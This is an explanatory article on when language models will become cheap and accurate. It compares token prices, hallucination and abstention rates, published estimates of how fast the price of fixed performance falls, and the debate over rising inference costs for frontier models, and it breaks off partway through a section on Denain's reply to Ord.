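# When will language models become cheap and accurate? Forecasts, evidence and expert disagreement

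## What it means for a language-model limit to be overcome

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People use them to answer questions, draft documents, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Two well-known limits are that running the models can take a lot of money and computing power, and that they sometimes state falsehoods in the same fluent, assured prose they use for truths.

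Forecasts of when these limits will be overcome range from very soon to never. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but a good part of it comes from forecasters answering different questions or using "cheap" and "accurate" without attaching numbers to them.

### Tokens, training and inference

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and sellers charge by the token. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. The ratio differs in other languages, and two models can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens.

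Language models cost money both to train and to use. Training begins with pre-training, in which developers run the model on an immense body of text and adjust its internal connection strengths, called weights, when it predicts the text badly. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

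Inference means running the trained model to produce answers. A developer pays for a training run once, but every question adds to the cost of inference. Since 2025, developers have also used inference to improve results by having the model write long intermediate steps before it answers, which takes more computing power.

### What a query costs

Companies that sell access to their models usually charge per million tokens, with one rate for input (what the user sends) and a higher one for output (what the model writes). As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-range model, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those rates, sending 1,000 tokens (about 750 words) and getting 500 back costs 0.7 cents.

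- Input: 1,000 × $2 / 1,000,000 = $0.002
- Output: 500 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.005
- Total: $0.007, or 0.7 cents

The same query costs very different amounts on other models. The table adds two more models from Anthropic and two from OpenAI's *Pricing* as of September 2026.

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost of the query |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.035 cents |
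| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | 0.08 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | 0.7 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 2.8 cents |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | 3.5 cents |

So there is a hundredfold spread before anyone has asked whether the answers are equally good.

Even for one model, the list price alone doesn't determine what a query costs. Many models write reasoning tokens while working towards an answer, and OpenAI bills these as output even though they aren't part of the reply the user sees. At the $2 and $10 rates, a model that writes 4,500 reasoning tokens before a 500-token answer costs 5.2 cents, more than seven times the 0.7 cents for the same answer without them. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, so a single search costs one cent, more than the whole 0.7-cent query, and the model then has to read the results. Anthropic also halves its token prices for customers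 who can wait for a batch of answers. OpenAI advises customers to compare the total cost of finishing a representative task, since a lower price per token can still mean a bigger bill.

### Four separate questions

"When will language models be cheap and accurate?" contains at least four questions:

1. When will today's performance be cheap?
2. When will the best performance be cheap?
3. When will models know more facts?
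4. When will models stop stating what they do not know?

The two questions about cost differ in whether the level of performance stays fixed. The question about today's performance concerns the price at fixed performance, which is the lowest price at which a buyer can get a given score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), tracked over the years. The question about the best performance concerns the cost of using a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models available at the time. These can move in opposite directions, and lately they have. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the price of a given score was falling 5- to 10-fold a year while the price of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold. Someone who says AI is getting much cheaper and someone who says it is getting much more expensive can therefore both be reading the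 data correctly.

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. An abstention is a reply such as "I don't know" in place of an answer. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots in November 2025 what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, though any of them could have abstained or asked where the letters came from.

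A language model can guess less without knowing more. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's older models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. Its successor, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The share of correct answers alone would suggest no improvement or a slight decline, even though the number of wrong answers fell by about two-thirds.

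The two abilities also seem to depend on different things. Among the still older models in OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the small ones answered fewer questions correctly than the large ones, probably because they had stored less knowledge. But models that reasoned before answering declined more often than models that didn't, whatever their size. For example, the small reasoning model o1-mini answered fewer questions correctly than the larger GPT-4o and also declined more often.

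This distinction affects forecast dates because a model could stop hallucinating without answering every question correctly. No model will ever answer everything correctly, since some questions have no answer that anyone could find. But a model can decline those questions, which is why OpenAI maintains both that accuracy will never reach 100% and that hallucinations are not inevitable. A program that replies "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates but is useless, so a forecast about hallucination has to specify how many questions the model must still answer.

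### Thresholds for "cheap" and "accurate"

Whether a language model is cheap depends on how much it is used and what it is compared with. A lawyer with one question can ignore a price of 0.7 cents, but a company sorting 100 million customer messages would pay $700,000 at that rate, or $35,000 if Claude Haiku 5.5 is good enough for the job. Anthropic prices a sample one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5.5, one of its stronger models, at 58 cents. That is cheap next to a programmer's hourly wage, but the comparison doesn't account for the quality of the work.

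The cost and accuracy limits partly overlap, because someone has to check work that might be wrong. If a person who earns $30 an hour spends two minutes verifying the 0.7-cent answer, the checking costs a dollar, more than 140 times the price of the answer. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* makes the general point that double-checking can use up the time a tool was supposed to save. For work of this kind, a lower error rate (the share of all questions that get a false answer) would help much more than a further tenfold price cut, which would save less than a cent per answer.

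The error rate people can accept varies even more than the price. Someone who asks for twenty ideas for a school project loses a few seconds if three of them rest on mistakes. In court filings, the tolerance for invented cases is effectively zero. Under the Florida Supreme Court's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), anyone who signs a filing must represent that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Sanctions can include a reprimand, dismissal of the case and attorney fees, according to the ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine.

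Small error rates also add up over a long document. If a model gets 1% of citations wrong and the errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has an 18% chance of containing at least one bad one. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is still about 2%. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that in December 2025 a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, held an estimated 712 court decisions worldwide that dealt with hallucinated content, about 90% of them from that year.

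Kalai and colleagues put a number on how bad a mistake is by using a scoring rule in which a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model with probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p)L points if it answers, which is more than the 0 it would get for abstaining only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). That threshold is 50% when L is 1, 75% when L is 3 and 90% when L is 9. They give a hallucination about how much weight an elevator can carry as an example of a mistake that deserves a high L. An invented meaning for an acronym might deserve a low one.

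The same model can be accurate enough for one job and far short of the accuracy another requires, so there is no single date on which language models become accurate. Using evidence up to December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concluded that available techniques reduce failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

### What a checkable forecast contains

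To be checkable, a forecast needs a quantity, a test that measures it, a threshold and a date. "Hallucinations will be a solved problem in a few years" specifies none of these, so nobody could mark it right or wrong. Here are two invented examples of checkable forecasts, one for each limit.

| Part | Cost forecast | Accuracy forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Total price of running the test | Shares of right and wrong answers |
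| Test | FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | SimpleQA, without web search |
| Threshold | A tenth of what Claude Fable 5.2 costs, for at least the same score | At least 70% right and at most 1% wrong |
| Date | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2027 |

The cost forecast uses the price of the whole test rather than the price per token, because a model with cheap tokens may use far more of them. Gundlach and colleagues measure cost this way, multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the prices at the time. The accuracy forecast has a 70% floor because a model could otherwise pass by abstaining on every question. Without the 1% ceiling, a knowledgeable model that guesses whenever it is stuck might also pass. If web search is allowed, the test mostly measures how well a model finds and reads pages, which is useful to know but different from what the model knows unaided.

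A checkable forecast can come true on its test while users notice little difference, because benchmark performance often overstates usefulness in practice. The International AI Safety Report calls this the "evaluation gap", and one cause it lists is that models have sometimes trained on the test questions. A precise forecast on an imperfect test is still more useful than a vague one, because people can't agree on whether a vague forecast failed.

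### The two positions

The same performance costs a fraction as much each year, so optimists expect whatever looks expensive now to become cheap, and later too cheap for most people to think about. They see falsehoods as an engineering problem too. In their view, better training adds to a model's knowledge, search fills many of the gaps, and developers can teach a model to hold back when its confidence is low, once they decide to reward that behaviour. They expect today's models to be obsolete in a year or so, so when they read about an error, they want to know which model made it and whether anyone still uses that model.

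Pessimists doubt that current trends will produce models that are both cheap and accurate. A cheaper version of last year's model doesn't help someone who needs this year's, and each improvement in the best models seems to take more computing than the one before. Pessimists also argue that models learn to produce likely text, which is often but not always true. "They're plausibility engines," Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the AI company Scaled Cognition, told Axios. Search reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. As errors become rarer and better written, people stop looking for them, so the ones that remain may do more damage. A pessimist can accept that prices and error rates are falling and still expect error rates to level off above what a court or a hospital needs.

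## How fast a given level of performance gets cheaper

Everyone who has measured the price of a given level of AI performance agrees that it falls over time, but they disagree about how fast. Published estimates of the annual reduction factor (the number the price is divided by each year) range from under 2 to 900. A price takes almost seven years to fall a hundredfold at a factor of 2, and about eight months at a factor of 900. Most of this spread comes from differences in method. Studies that count the whole cost of an answer and follow the cheapest model at each level of performance mostly find factors between 5 and 13.

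### From a list of prices to a yearly rate

Researchers measure the price of a fixed level of performance by picking a benchmark and a target score, then finding the cheapest model that reaches the target at each date. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, calls this measure "expenditure at fixed score". It is undefined until some model can reach the target, so it only tracks the price of things AI can already do.

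Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published a set of such price series in 2025. The target in one of them is GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. Each row below is a model that scored at least 33% and cost less than every earlier model that did. Prices are averages that weight input tokens three times as heavily as output tokens.

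| Date | Cheapest model so far | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | 33% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 50% |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | 36% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 33% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 39% |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 53% |

The price fell about 312-fold in 21 months, or 27-fold a year if you only look at the first and last rows. Epoch AI used another reasonable method, fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all six prices, and reported 40-fold a year, about 50% higher. On a logarithmic scale, a fall from $10 to $1 counts the same as a fall from $1 to 10 cents, so a steady percentage decline looks like a straight line. The crash in early 2024 makes Epoch AI's line steeper than one drawn from the first price to the last.

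### The MIT estimate

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT calculated the price of running a whole benchmark rather than the price per token. They took token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark database and past prices from archived copies of the website of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and tracks their prices. For each model they used the cheapest seller's price, with data from April 2024 to November 2025. They published the paper in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026.

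The analysis used three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a set of mock problems for the AIME (an American high-school mathematics contest), and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. GPQA Diamond had the most data, with 138 prices from 93 models. SWE-bench Verified had only 21 prices from 19 models.

Two models rarely get exactly the same score, so comparing only exact matches would throw away most of the data. Gundlach and colleagues used a regression that estimates the effect of the score and the effect of time together:

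log(price of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × log-odds(score) + β₂ × time + error

β₁ measures how much more a better score costs on a given date, and β₂ measures how the price of the same score changes from year to year. With natural logarithms, the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year, so a β₂ of −1.67 means a factor of 5.3.

The regression uses the log-odds of a score Y, ln(Y / (1 − Y)), instead of the plain percentage because points get harder to gain near the top of a test. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. In plain percentages, the second improvement would be half the size of the first.

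The main regression excludes every model that an earlier model beat on both score and price. For example, it excludes a new model that scores 60% for $2 if buyers can already get 65% for $1, because nobody who cares about cost would choose the new one. The remaining models, which economists call the Pareto frontier, account for 53 of the 135 data points on GPQA Diamond.

| Benchmark | Data points | Annual reduction factor | 90% confidence interval |
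|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME problems | 42 | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The headline "5 to 10 times cheaper a year" is a rounded summary of these rows. The intervals are wide, and the one for software engineering is almost useless. It extends below 1, which would mean that the price had risen, so the 13 data points can't rule out that fixing bugs got no cheaper, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge. Unfortunately, SWE-bench Verified is the closest of the three benchmarks to work that people pay for.

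When they kept all the models, the factors dropped to 3.8 on GPQA Diamond, 7.0 on the AIME problems and 1.6 on SWE-bench Verified. They think this is mostly because developers build many models to be fast, or good at things these benchmarks don't test. The higher figures therefore apply to a buyer who always looks for the best deal. Someone who stays with one model may see no drop in price, since companies rarely change the price of an existing proprietary model. Gundlach and colleagues found one such change in their data.

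How fast the price falls also depends on how good the model has to be. In GPQA Diamond results grouped by score, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest. One suggested explanation is that techniques such as distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, may do more for the stronger models.

I suspect that age explains much of the gap too.

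The highest band holds scores that no model could reach until recently, and prices fall fastest for new abilities. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the price of a newly reached score falls 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. One explanation they offer is that a company can charge a premium for a new ability until rivals sell it too. If so, the 31-fold figure describes the period soon after models reach a performance level and is a poor guide to the next ten years.

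### Why other estimates are higher or lower

The phrase "10x a year" comes from *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), published by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Appenzeller looked for the cheapest model that scored at least 42 on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. In November 2021, only GPT-3 did, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later, Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, did so at 6 cents per million tokens, a thousandfold fall, or 10-fold a year. For a score of 83, the price fell 62-fold in about 20 months, or roughly 12-fold a year.

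As an AI investor, Appenzeller has an interest in this conclusion, but anyone can check the arithmetic, and later work by other groups reached similar estimates. The method has bigger problems. Appenzeller counted the price per token, looked at only a few developers' models, and warned that some of those models may have trained on MMLU questions. A score of 42 was also low by 2024 standards.

Epoch AI's 2025 analysis gave a much wider range, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. It tracked the lowest price of matching each new record score on six benchmarks. The steepest trend is for GPT-4o's score of 53% on GPQA Diamond. The lowest price for that score fell from $7.50 to 12 cents per million tokens between May and December 2024, with only two other models in between. A line through those four points falls at nearly 900-fold a year, but it covers only seven months, and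 nobody has seen a price fall 900-fold over a full year.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their own estimate is so much lower than Epoch AI's:

- They count all the tokens a model uses, while Epoch AI compared prices per token and left out reasoning models, which write far more tokens.
- Their data start in April 2024, so they miss whatever happened in the very first years of the market.
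- They have almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

The second reason, the later start date, doesn't fit well with Epoch AI's results. When Epoch AI dropped all data from before January 2024, its median price decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year, so a later start should have given Gundlach and colleagues a higher number. Token counts and the larger sample seem more likely to explain the gap. However, Epoch AI checked token use in six of its trends, and the largest difference it found was a 200-fold fall in the cost of running the test, compared with a 400-fold fall in the price per token.

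Epoch AI no longer relies on the 2025 range. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that a given level of performance gets "very roughly" 5 to 10 times cheaper each year. A footnote describes the earlier analysis as less than ideal evidence because it excludes reasoning models and is unusually exposed to models tuned to the benchmarks.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, came out far lower than the rest. Du, an economist's-style study of 62 milestone prices from 2020 to 2026,

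 sorts models by their price per million input tokens: economy models cost less than $0.50, mid-tier models $0.50 to $5, and flagships more than $5. The price of economy models halved every 1.10 years and that of mid-tier models every 1.55 years, which correspond to annual factors of about 1.9 and 1.6. Flagship prices followed no clear trend.

These numbers are low because the tiers hold price roughly constant and let performance change. Similarly, the average price of phones that cost between $200 and $500 would hardly move even if the phones got much better every year. The tiers also aren't entirely consistent, since Du illustrates the mid-tier trend with GPT-4 at $30, a flagship price. Elsewhere, Du estimates that the cost of equivalent quality fell 99.3% between early 2023 and late 2025. That is about 6-fold a year, well within the range that Gundlach and colleagues found.

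The most recent estimate, by Roodman and Bye for Epoch AI, is that the cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year. They tracked the lowest cost per question of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter, which leaves about 8%, or a thirteenth, of the starting cost after a year. It fell faster in mathematics (16-fold to 19-fold a year) than in games (7-fold to 10-fold), and Gundlach and colleagues also found their fastest fall in mathematics. The direct measurements start in 2023. The earlier part of the published five-year curve is an extrapolation, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*.

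| Estimate | What the price covers | What stays fixed | Period | Annual reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | A million tokens | MMLU score | 2021–2024 | 10 |
| Epoch AI (2025) | A million tokens, no reasoning models | Scores on six benchmarks | 2021–2025 | 9 to 900, median 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole benchmark run | Scores on three benchmarks | 2024–2025 | 5 to 10 |
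| Du | A million input tokens | Price tier | 2020–2026 | 1.6 to 1.9 |
| Roodman and Bye | A benchmark question | Scores on five benchmarks | 2023–2026 | 13 |

The estimates by Gundlach and colleagues and by Roodman and Bye are the most useful for estimating what a task will cost, because both include the extra tokens that reasoning models write. But both rely on benchmark scores, which can overstate how useful a model is, especially a small model tuned to a test. The cost of everyday work is therefore probably falling somewhat more slowly than they suggest. Roodman and Bye consider their numbers reasonably representative but warn against reading them as exact.

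The average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41% from its peak in March 2026, from $1.15 to 68 cents, according to data from the corporate spending platform Ramp (Fortune, 2026). Part of the drop came from customers moving to weaker models, as the share of usage going to frontier models fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Because the average reflects both price cuts and changes in what businesses buy, it doesn't measure the price of a fixed level of performance.

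### Hardware, algorithms and competition

Gundlach and colleagues attribute the fall in price to chips that do more computing per dollar, better methods that need less computing for the same result (algorithmic progress), and competition that reduces the profit margins of the companies that sell access.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, help separate the effect of better technology on prices from that of thinner profit margins. If one seller charges far more than the chips cost, another can offer the same model for less, so prices should stay close to cost. A fall in open-weight prices should therefore reflect better technology rather than thinner margins. The open-weight price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 a year on the AIME problems.

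They then took out the contribution of hardware. They assumed that the cost of a fixed amount of computing drops 30% a year, which is a factor of 1 / 0.7, or 1.43. Dividing 4.6 and 4.7 by 1.43 leaves 3.2 and 3.3, and this is where their estimate of about 3-fold a year from algorithmic progress comes from. Whatever the full sample gained beyond the open-weight models is a rough measure of competition. Their published factors imply this split:

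| Benchmark | Hardware | Algorithms | Competition | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.43 | 3.2 | 1.15 | 5.3 |
| AIME problems | 1.43 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 11.7 |

Algorithms make the largest contribution in both rows, and its size is nearly the same on the two benchmarks. Competition accounts for nearly all the difference between 5.3 and 11.7.

The 3-fold figure is less certain than that agreement suggests. Its 90% intervals run from about 1.5 to 7 on GPQA Diamond and from 1.4 to 8 on the AIME problems. It also applies only to the models that offered the best value. Across all the open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, the price of a given score fell only 1.2-fold a year. After the hardware adjustment, the factor is 0.85, so a typical open-weight model needed slightly more computing for the same score as time went on.

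The algorithmic factor also depends a little on the hardware number. The Epoch AI analysis that Gundlach and colleagues cite is titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, and a 30% gain in performance per dollar is a factor of 1.3, not 1.43. Using 1.3 raises the algorithmic factor to about 3.5.

For outside support, they cite Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who measured a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency between 2023 and 2025 with the hardware held constant. That is about 1.8-fold a year, which supports a rate slower than 3-fold a year and is close to the 1.7-fold that Gundlach and colleagues found for the weakest models.

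Du agrees that hardware isn't the main cause, and attributes almost none of the fall in price to it. But the rest is a residual, the part that the measured inputs don't explain, and it could come from shrinking profit margins as easily as from better software.

There is direct evidence that margins affect prices. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, its first reasoning model. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a rival reasoning model, at 55 cents. Du argues that if reasoning were inherently expensive to provide, no firm could profitably sell it at that price. Du also finds that the market's price trend changed in May 2024, when OpenAI offered GPT-4-level performance for $5 instead of $30 and DeepSeek entered with a model at 14 cents. Price competition continued in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within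 six weeks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*.

Competition can only push a price down to cost, so a company can give up a large profit margin only once. Algorithmic progress has no such obvious limit, so a 3-fold fall in price each year is a sensible cautious estimate for anyone who doubts that the recent pace can last.

### How engineers make the same answer cheaper

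To write one token, a computer multiplies the model's weights by numbers that represent the text so far. Engineers save money by using fewer weights per token, making each operation cheaper, or getting the model to write fewer tokens.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them, so it uses only some of its weights at a time. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token, which Du counts as an 18-fold saving in computation compared with using every weight every time. A conventional, or dense, model of the same quality would probably need fewer than 671 billion weights, so the practical saving is smaller.

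Gundlach and colleagues found that many of the best deals among stronger open-weight models were mixture-of-experts models, while dense models remained cheaper at the lowest levels of accuracy. They guess that each expert needs a certain minimum size to be useful. Routing tokens and passing data between experts also adds overhead that a small model can't easily offset. They caution that mixture-of-experts models tend to be newer, so other improvements may explain part of their lead.

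In distillation, developers have a strong, expensive model write many worked answers, then train a smaller model to imitate them. The small model performs far better than it would have after ordinary training, and each token costs less than the large model's because there are fewer weights to multiply. But Epoch AI observes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so part of the measured price fall may not carry over to real tasks. Epoch AI also expects that models below a certain size can't have strong general abilities, however well developers distil them.

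Developers can also make small models stronger by training them on much more text. Appenzeller noted in 2024 that a model with 1 billion weights could outperform a model with 175 billion from three years earlier, largely for this reason.

Other savings come from the software that serves the model to users. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than writing them one by one. A model also keeps intermediate results for everything it has read, and these fill up a chip's memory. Engineers compress them, move them to cheaper memory or store them in small blocks that waste less space. Quantization stores each number in fewer bits. Appenzeller expected a move from 16 bits to 4 to give at least a fourfold gain, but was less sure that quantization could keep producing gains, and there aren't many bits left to remove.

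A newer model may also need fewer tokens for the same result, so the total cost can fall even if the price per token rises. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December 2025. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or a little over fivefold a year.

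### Training to a fixed level

The computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance has also fallen. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied this in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), and Gundlach and colleagues applied their idea of algorithmic progress to inference. Both groups looked at how much less computing the same result takes as methods improve, leaving aside better chips.

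More recently, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that models become about 3 times cheaper to develop each year, thanks to new training techniques and better data. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, the best open pre-trained model at its release, which took a tenth of the computing used to train Llama 3, the next best. At that rate, if training a model costs $100 million today, training an equally good one in two years would cost about $11 million, even as companies spend more and more on the most advanced models.

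Du cites a larger gap, between DeepSeek-V3, at $5.4 million, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at $340 million. But the models weren't built to the same level of performance, so the 63-fold difference doesn't measure how much cheaper a fixed level has become.

The 3-fold gains in training and inference are not independent, so multiplying them would be a mistake. A developer who trains a small model for longer pays more up front to save on every later answer. Similarly, distillation requires someone to first pay to build the strong model that the small one imitates.

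### What happens to a $100 task

If a task costs $100 in model fees today and the price falls by the same factor every year, it will cost $1 after ln(100) / ln(factor) years.

| Annual reduction factor | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Years until it costs $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10 | $1 | 2.0 |
| 5 | $20 | $4 | 2.9 |
| 3 | $33 | $11 | 4.2 |
| 1.7 | $59 | $35 | 8.7 |

The factor of 10 is Appenzeller's estimate, and Gundlach and colleagues give a range of 5 to 10. Algorithmic progress alone would give a factor of 3, if chips stopped improving and competition could not reduce profit margins any further. The factor of 1.7 is the rate for the weakest models on GPQA Diamond.

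The uncertainty within a single estimate matters about as much as the choice between 10 and 3. The 90% interval for GPQA Diamond, 2.4 to 11.5, implies a date between 1.9 and 5.1 years away. For software engineering, the corresponding range is from 1.3 years to never.

A constant factor is also a simplification, because prices fall much faster for newly reached levels of performance. If the task needs a level that models first reached two years ago, Roodman and Bye's 4.7-fold rate is a better starting point than their 13-fold average. It gives 3.0 years instead of 1.8, and longer if the price decline keeps slowing.

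The customer also has to switch to cheaper models as they appear and accept today's quality. Someone who always moves to the newest model may see their bill rise. The table covers only model fees, not the cost of checking the result.

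## Why the newest models can cost more to use while prices fall

The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, and for the best models the number of tokens has grown faster than the price has fallen. In a hypothetical example from Gundlach and colleagues, inference gets 10 times cheaper, but raising the best score by one more percentage point takes 100 times as much of it. The new record then costs 100 / 10 = 10 times what the old one did, while the old score costs a tenth of what it used to.

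OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in 2023 and $10 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That threefold price drop saves nothing if the newer model uses three times as many tokens, and reasoning models often use far more than that. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that Anthropic's first reasoning model could make good use of about 30 times as many tokens as the ordinary model it was probably built from.

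### What a record score costs

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running each benchmark on the record-holding model at the time. That cost rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. The range is rough because each benchmark had only five to seven record-setting data points. The most expensive example they mention is OpenAI's o3 model, which cost about $3,000 per task when run at high effort in late 2024 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

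They also estimated how fast scores would have improved if nobody had spent more. One regression relates the log-odds of a score to the date alone. Another adds the logarithm of the cost of the run, so the effect of the date shows the improvement at constant cost. These are the results for the models on the Pareto frontier:

| Benchmark | Yearly gain in log-odds | Yearly gain at constant cost | Share that remains |
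|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 | 52% |
| AIME problems | 2.60 | 2.20 | 85% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.10 | 0.89 | 81% |

On GPQA Diamond, a score of 50% would rise to 79% in a year on the trend that ignores cost, and to 66% on the trend that holds cost fixed. So about half of the measured progress on that test came with higher spending, compared with less than a fifth on mathematics and software. Gundlach and colleagues also found that record-setting models improved faster than the cost-adjusted trend, by 48% on GPQA Diamond, 12% on SWE-bench Verified and 14% on the AIME problems.

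The GPQA result is an association, since developers were improving their data and methods in the same months that they let models reason for longer. It also depends on which models you include, because controlling for cost made no difference to the trend among the seven record-setting data points alone. The software estimate again uses only 13 data points.

The mathematics result is more robust and more encouraging for buyers. A model that cost 10 cents to run on the AIME problems did about as well as a $1 model had done three months earlier. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning helped in mathematics and software without directly raising the cost of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to answers that pass a check. Ord, however, thinks its gains come mostly through longer, more expensive answers.

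### Ord's case that the costs will persist

Ord starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. One shows how scores on AIME problems rise with the computing power used in reinforcement learning, and the other shows how they rise with the computing power used to answer, known as inference. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, about half as much. At that rate, matching the jump from 20% to 80% would take 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

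o3 also fits the pattern. OpenAI trained it with about 10 times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and it needed about a third as many tokens for the same score, so the extra training was worth about as much as tripling inference.

A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added little to the total cost of training while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of it. In Ord's illustration, going from o1 to o3 might have raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. But in July 2025 xAI presented Grok 4 as a model that had used as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. At that level, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by (1 + 10) / 2 = 5.5. Ord expects companies to manage one or two more such increases at most. After that, most further gains would have to come from models that write more before they answer, and customers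 would pay for those extra tokens every time.

Price data from Gundlach and colleagues give some independent support for the inference half of this argument. Their regression implies that if one model scores 20% on GPQA Diamond, a model that costs 100 times as much to run on the same date would score about 78%, close to Ord's 80%. The match may be partly luck, because the same regression gives a much steeper slope on the AIME problems.

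In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord examines how this affects the cost of long tasks. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Using a 2025 METR chart, Ord divided the model's cost for a task of that length by the task's length to get an hourly cost. The chart puts the cost of a human software engineer at $120 an hour.

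| Model | Cheapest hourly cost | Hourly cost near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | about $13, on 45-minute tasks | $120, on 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350, on 1.5-hour tasks |

Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence, since the chart covers only a few models and its prices for OpenAI's reasoning models may be several times too high. The models are also out of date, but the shape of the curves matters more than the dollar amounts. Each model is cheap on tasks well within its reach and gets much more expensive per hour as tasks approach its limit.

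### Denain's reply, and how far the two disagree

In a February 2026 reply to Ord, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI agreed that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from longer answers, and that having more customers doesn't spread out the cost of inference as it does the cost of training. They disagree about how long the extra cost lasts. Ord's hourly figures come from models that were among the best when released, so they can't show how much cheaper the same ability gets afterwards.

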